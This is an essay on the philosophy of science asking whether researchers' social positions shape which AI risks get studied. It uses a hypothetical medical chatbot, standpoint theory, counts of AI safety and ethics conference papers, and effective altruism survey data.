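# Weak and strong standpoint claims about which AI risks get studied

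## The weak claim, the strong claim and how to test them

AI risk researchers study harms ranging from a chatbot's bad medical advice to the loss of human control over very capable machines. A large share of them work at a few companies, universities and nonprofit organisations in the United States and Britain, and many came to the subject through the same few communities. People with such similar lives might overlook risks that others would notice at once. They might also keep misjudging the risks they do study, even when they work carefully. Critics of the field often shift between these two complaints, though they are separate and have separate remedies.

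The weak claim is that researchers' social positions affect which AI risks stand out to them and seem worth studying. The strong claim is that researchers' social positions affect what they can know about AI risks. Social position includes things like gender, race, country, class, profession and membership of a community. Stated this generally, the weak claim is hard to deny, and the interesting questions are how large the effect is and which topics are neglected. The strong claim is harder to assess, partly because people mean at least three things by it.

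### A chatbot that warns too politely

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The twelve evaluators who check it for safety speak English, Spanish and Mandarin between them, but the chatbot also answers in a fourth language that none of them speaks. When a patient on a blood thinner asks in English about a common painkiller, the chatbot warns against combining the two. In the fourth language, the warning is worded like polite advice to a guest to lie down after lunch, so speakers take it as kindness and ignore it. An evaluator who runs the reply through translation software reads "it is better to avoid this" and marks it as safe.

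When the evaluators drew up their list of tests, they thought of teenagers asking about overdoses and users trying to trick the system into dropping its rules. They didn't think hard about the fourth language, because none of them had a relative who speaks it. A nurse who grew up with it might have put it at the top of the list. If only the weak claim is true, people's backgrounds affect which tests they think of, but not the results. Once somebody proposes a proper test, the evaluators can hire interpreters, show the warning to two hundred speakers and count how many would still take the painkiller, and the count will be the same whoever does it.

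The access version of the strong claim is that some positions make certain evidence or concepts easier to obtain, and that sharing them can close the gap. The nurse hears patients joke about the polite machine. She also has a concept that the evaluators lack, that of a warning one may decline without being rude. The transcripts look fine to a reader without that concept, so the evaluators could have run tests in the language and still missed the problem. But once the nurse explains the formula and shares her notes, the evaluators can know what she knows.

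According to the warrant version, the same evidence can justify different conclusions for people in different positions. Suppose everyone now has the transcripts, the count from the two hundred speakers and the nurse's explanation. The nurse concludes that the chatbot is unsafe in her language, and the evaluators conclude that there is still too little evidence to say. A defender of the warrant version holds that both sides may be reasoning well and that neither has missed anything, because their positions help determine what the evidence supports.

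The limit version is the most ambitious. On this view people in some positions cannot know certain truths, or cannot know them well, however much others share with them. Perhaps only someone who has lived in the language can really know how the warning sounds to a frightened patient at night, and the evaluators' grasp of the danger would stay second-hand with every transcript in front of them. (Philosophers dispute whether outsiders in such cases cannot know or only fail to learn.)

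The line between access and warrant follows a distinction that Ashton and McKenna, in *Situating Feminist Epistemology*, take from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. Social factors may cause people to come across a piece of evidence, or they may determine what counts as evidence. Boghossian's example is the fossil record. A society's interests explain why anyone dug up the bones and studied them, but in his view the bones are evidence for dinosaurs whatever the society. Boghossian is defending a traditional theory of knowledge, and he grants that facts about a group may explain why it takes up some questions and leaves others. The weak claim and the access version are therefore compatible with the traditional theory, and only the idea that social factors determine what counts as evidence conflicts with it.

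Real cases are hard to sort, as Ashton and McKenna's example from research on hormones and behaviour shows. Sexual activity among rhesus monkeys peaks when the females ovulate, and researchers long tried to work out how the males could tell. It is the females who initiate it, partly by slapping the ground in front of a male. Scientists had published this observation more than thirty years before 1976, when one of the field's senior men distinguished active solicitation, "proceptivity", from receptivity. Kim Wallen, a specialist in the area, credits the women's movement, the growing number of female graduate students, or both. Ashton and McKenna argue that social factors shaped what counted as evidence here, because the men already had the observations but assumed that females were passive and so missed what the observations meant. That reading seems too strong. The field lacked a concept,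 and after someone supplied it, researchers accepted it, including the men. This looks like the access version, with a concept as the thing shared. Ashton and McKenna concede in a footnote that the boundary is untidy, because social values might also cause people to count something as evidence.

### Where an idea comes from and whether it is true

According to an old rule in the philosophy of science, the origin of an idea settles nothing about its truth. Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938) gave the rule its standard vocabulary. In Reichenbach's example, a sociologist might report that astronomers build telescopes to watch the stars, and that they are often musical and generally bourgeois. The link between telescopes and stars is part of the content of astronomy, but the music and the class background are not, so a philosopher of knowledge can ignore them.

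Scientists' actual thinking is vague and skips steps, so Reichenbach proposed that philosophers study a tidied version of it, a "rational reconstruction", which resembles a mathematician's published proof. How the mathematician found the proof belongs to the context of discovery, which covers how someone came to think of an idea or hypothesis. The published proof belongs to the context of justification, which covers how people test and support an idea, whoever thought of it. Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society* quotes in full the passage that names the two contexts, in which Reichenbach writes that epistemology is "only concerned with constructing the context of justification".

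Karl Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, distinguished more sharply between how an idea arises and how it is tested. How a new idea occurs to someone, whether it is a tune or a scientific theory, may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". That analysis concerns how the idea is tested. Scientists deduce consequences from the idea, check that these are consistent with one another, ask whether the theory would be an advance on its rivals, and finally compare its predictions with experiments and practical applications. A false prediction counts against the theory no matter who proposed it, while a true one only lets scientists keep the theory for the time being.

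This was not always the usual view. In *Values in Science*, Aufrecht (2010) retells a history by the philosopher Larry Laudan in which Bacon, Descartes, Leibniz and Newton all expected a theory to be justified by how it was derived from observation. Judging theories by their consequences seemed inferior, since a test can never rule out some other theory that nobody has thought of. That objection lost its force once philosophers stopped hoping for certainty, and Popper later mocked the older approach as proof by pedigree. Aufrecht's examples show why one might want to ignore where a theory came from. Sun worship inspired Kepler to put the sun at the centre of the earth's orbit. Trofim Lysenko wanted to feed the masses and used Marxist theory to guide his development of new ways of growing wheat. Kepler's astronomy survived testing and Lysenko's wheat failed, and nobody could have predicted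 either result from the motive.

In disputes about AI, the rule applies to both sides. If a worry about runaway machines began among young programmers in California, that is no reason to think it false. The answers of the two hundred speakers support the case against the chatbot, but the fact that a nurse raised it does not.

Philosophers have since given the two contexts so many meanings that Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, doubts these meanings share a common core. Reichenbach's reconstruction of a scientist's argument, for instance, has to keep any logical mistakes the scientist made, so for him the context of justification is where philosophers set the argument out, and judging it is a further task. In the most usable version, Paul Hoyningen-Huene and some later writers reduce the distinction to two questions about any claim: how did someone come to accept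 it, and is it justified? The weak claim is about how people come to hold their views and ask their questions. The warrant version is controversial because it is a thesis about justification itself.

Neither Reichenbach nor Popper claimed that good ideas would arise on their own. Popper's tests begin only after someone has proposed a hypothesis. If nobody proposes the hypothesis about polite warnings, nobody tests it, and the evaluators can follow their procedure perfectly without any sign that something is missing.

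### Choosing what to work on

Problem selection, the choice of which risks and questions to spend research effort on, fits neither the context of discovery nor the context of justification well. Funders and heads of laboratories argue about it, give reasons, and sometimes change their minds, so it is not a flash of inspiration. Yet their reasons do not show that any hypothesis is true. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) makes the general point that researchers judge how promising a line of work is before they discover anything, because they need to decide where to look, and that they use the same judgment to justify taking the work up.

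In 1977, Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, but they can pursue one without believing it, because it seems to deserve the work. The context of pursuit is how people decide that an idea or problem deserves further work before anyone has established it. This distinction explains how science can change. A new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than the established one, so scientists who worked only on the best-supported theory would never develop a replacement. Fischer uses Eli Lichtenstein's example of Copernicus, who had no finished system to set against Ptolemy's. He judged that further revision was unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that a more basic reorganisation might do better. Laudan had theories in mind, but Fischer notes that later philosophers have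 also applied the idea to questions and experiments, and these are closer to what a safety team has to choose between.

Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that the standards for pursuing a theory differ from those for accepting it. Analogies and rules of thumb are respectable grounds for trying out a theory, often because there is no evidence yet, but they are poor grounds for accepting one. Pursuit also leaves more room for pluralism, because two scientists who pursue contradictory theories may just be dividing up the work, whereas if they accept those theories, at least one of them is wrong. Following the American philosopher Charles Peirce, Duerr and Fischer also treat pursuit as an economic decision, in which researchers weigh how much they would learn, and how likely they are to learn it, against the resources the work will take.

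Duerr and Fischer do not expect anyone to do this weighing as an exact calculation, but even a rough version is useful because a researcher's social position can affect every part of it. The nurse thinks there is an even chance that the warnings fail in her language, while the evaluators, if asked, would say one in fifty. She has neighbours who would be hurt if they did. She could run a first check in a week with colleagues from her ward, while the evaluators would have to find and pay translators. Both sides could be sensible, given what each knows and cares about, and still end up with different lists.

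A difference in topics is therefore poor evidence for the strong claim. Reasonable people may pursue different things, and a field may be better off when they do. But the effects of such choices can last. Richardson points to what Reichenbach called "volitional bifurcations", decisions that are neither true nor false and that lead down paths that never rejoin. Reichenbach's first example was the choice of an aim for science. Researchers who spend ten years on one family of risks will understand that family well and the others badly, even if nobody's social position stopped them from knowing anything. The weak claim could therefore matter a great deal even if every version of the strong claim is false. Some philosophers doubt that the effect is confined to topics. Kathleen Okruhlik, for example, has argued that the choice of which rival theories to compare can affect the result of even a fair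 test.

### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory is the best-developed defence of something like the strong claim. Feminist scholars began developing it in the 1970s from the Marxist idea that workers are better placed than owners to understand how an economy runs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea back to Hegel's account of master and slave. Standpoint theorists disagree about much, but most defend some form of three theses.

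Alison Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) states the situated knowledge thesis as "social location systematically shapes and limits what we know". Wylie means location in a structure of power: the work people do, whom they depend on, and the concepts they have for describing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Terri Elliot in which one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp. In the thesis, "shapes" may mean only the weak claim, while "limits" could mean anything from the access version to the limit version. Much of the disagreement over standpoint theory comes from readers interpreting these words differently.

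According to the achievement thesis, a standpoint is a critical understanding that a group reaches by reflecting on its social position, usually through a shared political struggle. It does not come automatically with the position. The nurse has a perspective just by speaking the fourth language. She would begin to share a standpoint if she and her patients compared notes, noticed that software in their language is always worse, and started to ask who decides which languages get tested. Outsiders can join in. Hundleby, in *Thinking Outside-In*, describes a feminist standpoint as something anyone may take part in, and Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, points out that Hegel was not a slave and that John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass produced feminist knowledge.

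The epistemic advantage thesis is that people whom a society marginalises can come to know certain things, or know them better, partly because of that experience. Wylie's main example is the fictional Blanche, a Black domestic worker who solves a murder in Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Her white employers talk in front of her as if she were not there, so she hears things that others do not, and she checks them against what other domestic workers know. Her living depends on reading employers correctly, and she has no stake in their flattering picture of themselves. These advantages consist of evidence and skill, so they are close to the access version. Hundleby's examples of concepts that came out of feminism, such as "sexual harassment", are also close to it, because anyone can now use them and they led people to gather new kinds of evidence. Wylie acknowledges that the advantage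 has limits. For example, workers in a Mexican border factory know in detail how managers extract labour from them, but they may lack the information to explain why the factory came to their town.

Few if any standpoint theorists hold that oppressed people know better simply because they are oppressed, though critics often attribute this cruder view, called automatic privilege, to them. Wylie says it is unclear that any advocate of standpoint theory ever held it, and Harding writes that "female feminists are made, not born". Ashton and McKenna add that the advantage of a standpoint need not extend to every subject. Its defenders have to argue for it domain by domain, and the argument is easiest for claims about social relations. Speakers of a neglected language plausibly have an advantage in judging how their neighbours will react to a warning, but the claim that a marginal group has an advantage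 in judging whether a future AI system will deceive its developers needs a separate argument.

Position can also change what people study without any standpoint. The archaeology of gender is a very clear example of the weak claim. Wylie reports that nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Women did most of the new work on gender in archaeology, and they belonged to the first cohorts in which women made up more than a fifth of the profession. They put questions about women in the past on the agenda of the whole field.

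Harding argues that scientific method starts too late to govern problem selection, because its rules cover how researchers test hypotheses that somebody has already formulated. When separate teams repeat an experiment, differences in their results can reveal a bias that one team has and another lacks, but not a bias that every team shares. Shared assumptions have much of their effect earlier, when researchers decide what counts as a problem and which concepts to use in stating it. On the traditional view, this stage belongs to the context of discovery and is exempt from scrutiny. The twelve evaluators could repeat one another's tests for a year with perfect agreement and never try the fourth language. Harding's remedy is to start research from marginalised people's lives, which she writes supply "the scientific problems and the research agendas" and "not the solutions".

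Harding's argument still holds if outsiders can send in missing questions through a suggestion box, because somebody has to read the suggestions and decide which deserve money. That is a judgment about pursuit, and the same twelve people would make it with the same sense of what is likely and what is important. The argument supports both the weak claim and the access version.

Harding's support for anything stronger than the weak claim is less clear. She writes that a person's social situation "enables and sets limits on what one can know", which sounds like the limit version. Yet she traces the limit to dominant groups' failure to ask critical questions about received belief, and she expects men to learn to ask them, so people can lift the limit with effort. But she also thinks shared beliefs affect how researchers collect and interpret data as well as which topics they choose, and she denies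 that better method could ever make results value-neutral. That goes well past the weak claim, but it need not amount to the warrant version, since a bias that distorts everybody's reading of the data is a reason to say that everybody has read it badly.

### The sharing test

Each of these claims implies a different result for the sharing test. In this test, people in different positions receive the same evidence and arguments and discuss them for as long as they find it useful. The result is whatever disagreement remains.

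| Claim | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak claim | People study different topics | Topics may still differ, but anyone can check the results |
| Access version | Some people lack evidence or concepts that others have | The gap closes |
| Warrant version | People draw different conclusions | The difference persists, for reasons other than priors or values |
| Limit version | Some people lack knowledge that others have | The gap never closes |

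The proviso about priors and values is needed because people can still disagree after sharing their evidence, for ordinary reasons. A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing new evidence. Suppose the nurse begins 30 per cent confident that the chatbot endangers speakers of her language, while an evaluator begins at 1 per cent. They agree that the new results are ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten, which takes the nurse to about 81 per cent and the evaluator to about 9. They have seen the same results and interpreted them in the same way, yet they end up further apart. Traditional epistemologists would expect this, and two nurses with different priors would diverge just as much. If the nurse's 30 per cent rests on years of incidents on the ward, she has not yet shared all her evidence,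 and the case belongs under the access version.

A difference in values, by contrast, can lead two people to opposite decisions even when they agree on the probability of danger and every fact behind it. Suppose the nurse and the evaluator are now both 40 per cent confident that the chatbot is dangerous. The nurse thinks leaving a dangerous chatbot running is nine times worse than withdrawing a safe one, so she would withdraw it at any probability above 10 per cent. The evaluator thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and would withdraw it only above 50 per cent. The nurse therefore votes to withdraw the chatbot and the evaluator votes to keep it.

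The warrant version now applies only to a narrow class of cases, and the usual argument that such cases exist relies on background assumptions. In this argument, which Ashton and McKenna attribute to Helen Longino, data support a theory only together with further assumptions, and social values can legitimately help to supply these. Seventeenth-century astronomers looked for stellar parallax, the slight yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions that a moving earth should produce, and failed to find it. From the same data, those who assumed that the stars were near concluded that the earth stood still, while those who assumed that the earth moved concluded that the stars were very far away. But people can state assumptions like these, argue over them and sometimes test them, so a fair sharing test has to share them too. Ashton and McKenna say that examining the assumptions does not always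 end the dispute. The warrant version needs a dispute that continues after such examination, in which the assumptions also vary with social position and both sides remain justified.

Agreement can mislead too. Outnumbered twelve to one, the nurse may give up, and an observer who only counts votes would record that the gap had closed. It helps to ask people privately for their reasons as well as their conclusions. No study lasts long enough to confirm the limit version by showing that a gap will never close, since a gap that remains after a week of discussion might close after a year of language lessons. But a single evaluator who comes to understand the warning as the nurse does is enough to refute the limit version on this question.

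## What published AI safety papers study

The weak claim is about topics, so testing it requires a record of what AI safety researchers work on. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) compiled one from ten conferences. They collected the title and abstract of every main-track paper accepted between 2020 and 2025, and kept 69,290 papers after discarding 54 without a usable abstract. About three quarters come from four machine learning conferences (including NeurIPS and ICML), a fifth from three language processing conferences, and 2.5 per cent from three AI ethics conferences.

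Silva and Oduro asked what has happened to research on harm to Black people as AI safety has grown. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's 2003 argument that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as if he were humanity itself. If AI safety has inherited this habit, they expect its researchers to see harms that would affect this man as catastrophes and harms to Black people as bias. They derived three predictions from this and stated which results would contradict them. They predicted that research on race would remain absent from the conferences where safety papers appear, that safety researchers would rarely use evidence from people or deployed systems, and that authors who study racial harm would describe it as bias even when a safety measure causes it.

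### How language models sorted the papers

Language models sorted the papers in two stages. First, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation of narrower systems, or general machine learning. Ethics meant research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety covered attempts to understand highly capable systems, align them with what people intend, and prevent misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. The model's instructions were to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. The first stage kept 8,374 papers. A second model then read these with a much longer prompt, discarded those in which safety or ethics was only a side note, and recorded the topic, methods, evidence and treatment of race in the rest. That left 4,226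 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a model from a different family on samples of 400 and 454 papers. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note, but most papers passed this test, so two raters could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.46. It was 0.70 for whether a paper mentions harm to people and 0.91 for whether it names Black communities. One author then labelled all 131 disagreements by hand and agreed with the original labels in 96 of them. This is a reasonable check for obvious errors, but it cannot catch papers that both models misread in the same way.

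### What the safety papers are about

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). The share on ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and safety overtook it in 2025. A separate count of 55,794 papers at three machine learning conferences shows a similar rise in safety papers, from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. This is weaker confirmation than a fully independent count would give, because both counts used models from the same family and nearly the same classes.

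| Subfield | What the researchers do | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model computes its answers | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its failures | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist hostile inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 124 | 5.7% |
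| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise models more capable than the supervisor | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Test for harmful, biased or unreliable outputs | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develop theory about rational artificial agents | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk | Study deceptive models, test for dangerous skills, contain untrusted models, assess biological threats | 28 | 1.3% |
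| Everything else | Monitoring, governance, multi-agent safety and others | 81 | 3.7% |

The top three subfields account for 72 per cent of the safety papers. Safety researchers mostly experiment on models. Of their papers, 94 per cent rely on automated metrics, about 1 per cent study people, and 0.4 per cent audit a system. For ethics papers the figures are 69, 10.5 and 4.9 per cent. Only 246 safety papers, or 11.3 per cent, mention harm to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of ethics papers. This last comparison is a little unfair because the coding rules do not count catastrophic risk alone, even the risk of human extinction, as harm to people.

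Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and 6 of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents an interpretability method for image generators and applies it to bias, and the other draws on Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss the control of advanced AI. No safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focus on race, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only 3 describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

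Silva and Oduro conclude that all three expectations hold and that the line between catastrophe and bias is "not drawn by severity; it follows whose harm is at stake". In support, they cite Gebru and Torres, who trace the field's origins to eugenics. Their data show that the line exists but cannot rule out severity as a reason for it, because nobody coded how severe the harms in each paper were. Researchers who ranked extinction above discrimination because extinction would kill everyone, including Black people, could produce the same counts. Silva and Oduro would answer that anti-Blackness has itself been catastrophic, and that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it. That may be right, but it is an argument about values and history that counting abstracts cannot settle.

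### How much depends on the definition

Some of the split follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treat the bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models. They therefore warn that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction". They chose this narrow definition of safety because it matches the frameworks in which AI companies set out which risks require them to act.

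To avoid the problem, they use three measures that they say do not depend on the class labels: how often safety papers mention race, the vocabulary authors use for racial harm, and where papers on race appear. The first does depend on the labels, because a bias paper that the rules class as ethics is not counted as a safety paper. The vocabulary is better evidence, although the model that coded it was given each paper's class. Relabelling papers would not change the conference figures, but a conference on fairness would be expected to attract papers on racial fairness.

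The field looks very different under other definitions of safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also counted robustness, verification and explainability as safety. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, but only 27 per cent of these met the narrower definition. Most of the others were classified as reliability or general machine learning. The two classifications agreed on 81 per cent of ethics papers.

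For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added some influential papers by hand, for a total of 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that make a classifier unreliable. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence against equating AI safety with existential risk, but the result partly reflects their search terms, since searching for "robust" finds papers on robustness. They acknowledge that they also left out online forums that are central to discussion in some AI safety communities.

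The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They care about the boundary because it affects which research gets priority and whom policymakers consult. If all 4,226 ethics papers counted as safety, the share of safety papers that focus on race would rise from about 0.1 per cent (2 of 2,182) to about 4 per cent (254 of 6,408) without any researcher changing topic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not count all of them, since some ethics research is about justice or legitimacy rather than harm. But the share can change so much with the definition of safety that it is weak evidence about what researchers care about.

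### Who works with whom

Measures of co-authorship depend less on the names of fields, though they still depend on them somewhat. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, with 20,690 authors. They classified the authors by the keywords in their papers and linked those who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same group. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random.

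Their other figures make the "schism" they describe look less dramatic. About half of the authors in the network have a mixed record. Two ethics authors are less likely to be within five steps of each other (15.0 per cent) than an ethics author and a safety author. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure is still 53 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration does not depend on which authors are labelled safety or ethics.

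Membership of a community is a social position, so the weak claim predicts a divided network. The network would also be divided if people simply wrote papers with others who shared their interests. It cannot show whether people took up a topic because of their community or joined the community because of the topic.

### Do the topics reflect who the researchers are?

Neither Silva and Oduro nor Roytburg and Miller recorded the authors' gender, race, country or class. The closest precedent, from a neighbouring field, is Tao and Varshney's *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021), which used names to estimate the gender and ethnicity of 103,094 machine learning authors. The average estimated probability of being male was 73 per cent for authors who had written only on machine learning and society, against 79 per cent for those who had never written on it.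 The corresponding estimates were 7.1 against 5.7 per cent for being Black, and 9.7 against 7.7 per cent for being Hispanic.

These differences support the weak claim, but they are small and the pattern is inconsistent. The estimated white share also rose, from 50 to 57 per cent, although white researchers are already overrepresented in the field. The 1,730 authors who had written both kinds of paper were demographically similar to the majority. Tao and Varshney use a distinction from the sociologist Robert Merton that closely resembles the one between the weak and strong claims. Insiders and outsiders may ask different questions about a group, or they may be unable to reach the same findings even on the same question. The counts are relevant only to the first possibility.

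In a simple version of the weak claim, researchers study what people like them fear. Catastrophe is the most famous fear in AI safety, yet the four subfields that Silva and Oduro tie to it contain just 28 papers: 14 on scheming, 11 on dangerous capabilities, 2 on control and 1 on biorisk. The separate count found more papers in the same four subfields, 101 of 2,328 (4.3 per cent), perhaps because it includes 2026. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney (2024) reviewed 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the gaps Delaney identified was "model organisms of misalignment", small demonstrations of deception and other worrying behaviour that researchers build to test safety methods.

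The count of 28 papers understates the fear, though. Each paper has one primary topic, so a paper on reading a model's internal states to catch it lying would probably count as interpretability. Many researchers defend interpretability and scalable oversight as preparation for machines that people can't supervise directly, and much work on catastrophe never goes to a conference. Still, if fear alone determined the topics, there would probably be more than one biorisk paper in six years.

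Conference norms probably explain some of the pattern. According to *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), even papers in the application tracks of machine learning conferences tend to rely exclusively on benchmarks, which are standard tests on fixed datasets. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes an annotation of 100 machine learning papers in which 87 per cent presented performance as valuable, 71 per cent mentioned no societal need or impact, and none mentioned justice. Since 97 per cent of safety papers appear at machine learning and language conferences, they may leave people out simply because papers there usually do. But those conferences also published two thirds of the ethics papers, so they do accept work on ethics. They may favour the ethics topics that fit their norms, since almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy.

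Automated tests are also much cheaper than studies of people. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle to research with people, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Worries about careers and publication scored about 1. One interviewee estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 a paper. Another lost a grant and could not run a $300,000 study. Researchers in every discipline valued studies of people more than they practised them, so lack of interest alone does not explain the shortage.

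In one of these interviews, a theoretical researcher said she avoided studies of people for fear that colleagues would think "I am just here because I'm a woman". Her gender affected her choice of method by pushing her towards the same work as the men around her. If many women respond this way, their papers will look like everyone else's, and an analyst who simply counts papers might wrongly conclude that gender has no effect.

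The evidence on funding is mixed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have far more citations than those from leading universities, mainly because of work on alignment and pre-release testing. In the separate count, however, only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, and the share fell to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most authors seem to choose these topics without money from specialist funders, though they may be following the most cited papers. An effect of funding could also be consistent with the weak claim, because funders have social positions too. If grant-makers from one community decide what to fund, their backgrounds can affect the topics even when the researchers' own do not.

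The most charitable explanation is a division of labour in which ethics researchers cover discrimination and safety researchers cover advanced systems. On Duerr and Fischer's account of pursuit, this could be sensible even if everyone agreed on all the facts. But it works only if each side uses what the other finds, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classes 95.4 per cent of papers in the two fields as disengaged from the other side. Silva and Oduro point to findings that could get lost. Several papers show that toxicity filters and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but their authors frame them as ethics, even though the engineers who build the filters most need to read them.

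### What an author-level study would need

Names are a poor guide to authors' backgrounds. Tao and Varshney warn that their method confuses Hispanic names with white southern European ones, and *Who benefits from altmetrics?* (2023) notes that guesses about gender are less accurate for non-Western names. Investigators can also infer little from names about class or membership of a community such as effective altruism. They would have to ask researchers about their backgrounds, ideally before the researchers settled on a topic, and then follow them for several years. They would also need to ask who chose the topic of each paper, since a paper with eight authors may reflect the interests of only one of them.

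If researchers with the same training, employer and funding choose different topics, and the differences correlate with their backgrounds, that would be good evidence for the weak claim. If they choose the same topics, the result is harder to interpret, because background may already have affected which employer hired them or which funder they approached. Investigators should therefore report results both with and without controlling for training, employer and funding. They should also include rejected papers, preprints and abandoned projects, to separate what people wanted to study from what conferences accepted. They should classify topics under both narrow and broad definitions of safety, without knowing whose work they are classifying.

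Even then, researchers could learn little from the study about the rarest topics. At a rate of 8 mentions of race per 2,182 papers, a group of authors with 200 safety papers would be expected to produce fewer than one that mentions it. If their backgrounds doubled that rate, the expected number would be only about 1.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

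## Who ranks AI risk first in surveys of effective altruists and AI experts

Surveys can ask people about their gender, age and community ties as well as the risks that worry them, while counts of conference papers show little about who the researchers are. The most detailed surveys cover effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many AI safety researchers and funders come from this movement, so its members' priorities affect which AI risks get studied.

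The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which asks effective altruists how the movement should divide its effort between causes such as global poverty, animal welfare and AI risk. In 2024, 69 per cent of respondents were men, 75 per cent were white, and the average age was 32. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so nobody can check how representative the respondents are, and the organisers suspect that the survey misses many less engaged members. Fewer than a fifth of respondents named research as their main way of having an impact. The survey therefore describes a group that some AI safety researchers and funders come from, but that consists mostly of other people.

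### What predicts a preference for longtermist causes

About 3,000 people took the 2022 survey. They rated each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority), and Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity came out highest. Effective altruists call AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other threats to humanity's survival "longtermist" causes, because people often defend work on them by its effect on the distant future. They call global poverty and mental health "neartermist" causes. Elsey and Moss scored each respondent by subtracting the person's average rating of the neartermist causes from the person's average rating of the longtermist ones, so someone who averages 4 on the longtermist causes and 3 on the neartermist ones scores +1.

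Elsey and Moss used a regression to estimate how the score varied with each of seven characteristics, holding the others fixed: age, year of joining, being white, being a man, being a student, living in the United States and being highly engaged with the movement. Engagement had the largest association with the score. Men, white respondents and younger respondents also leaned more towards longtermist causes, though the difference for white respondents was slight. Among highly engaged people, 47 per cent gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13 per cent only to neartermist ones. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent.

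About 1,850 people rated the causes in 2024, by which time AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty. AI risk was a top priority for 35 per cent of them, and global health and poverty for 30 per cent. Ballan's summary of the results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, describes engagement as by far the strongest predictor and demographic effects as small. When respondents divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes, highly engaged people gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and less engaged people gave 29.7 per cent.

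| Characteristic | Preference for longtermist over neartermist causes, 2022 | Share of resources for longtermist causes, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | Higher (largest association) | Higher (largest association) |
| Being a man | Higher | Marginally higher |
| Being white | Slightly higher | No substantial association |
| Being younger | Higher | No substantial association |

The two columns do not show that demographic differences faded in two years, because they measure different things. The 2024 analysts warn against treating one measure as a replacement for the other. The later sample was also smaller, which makes weak associations harder to detect.

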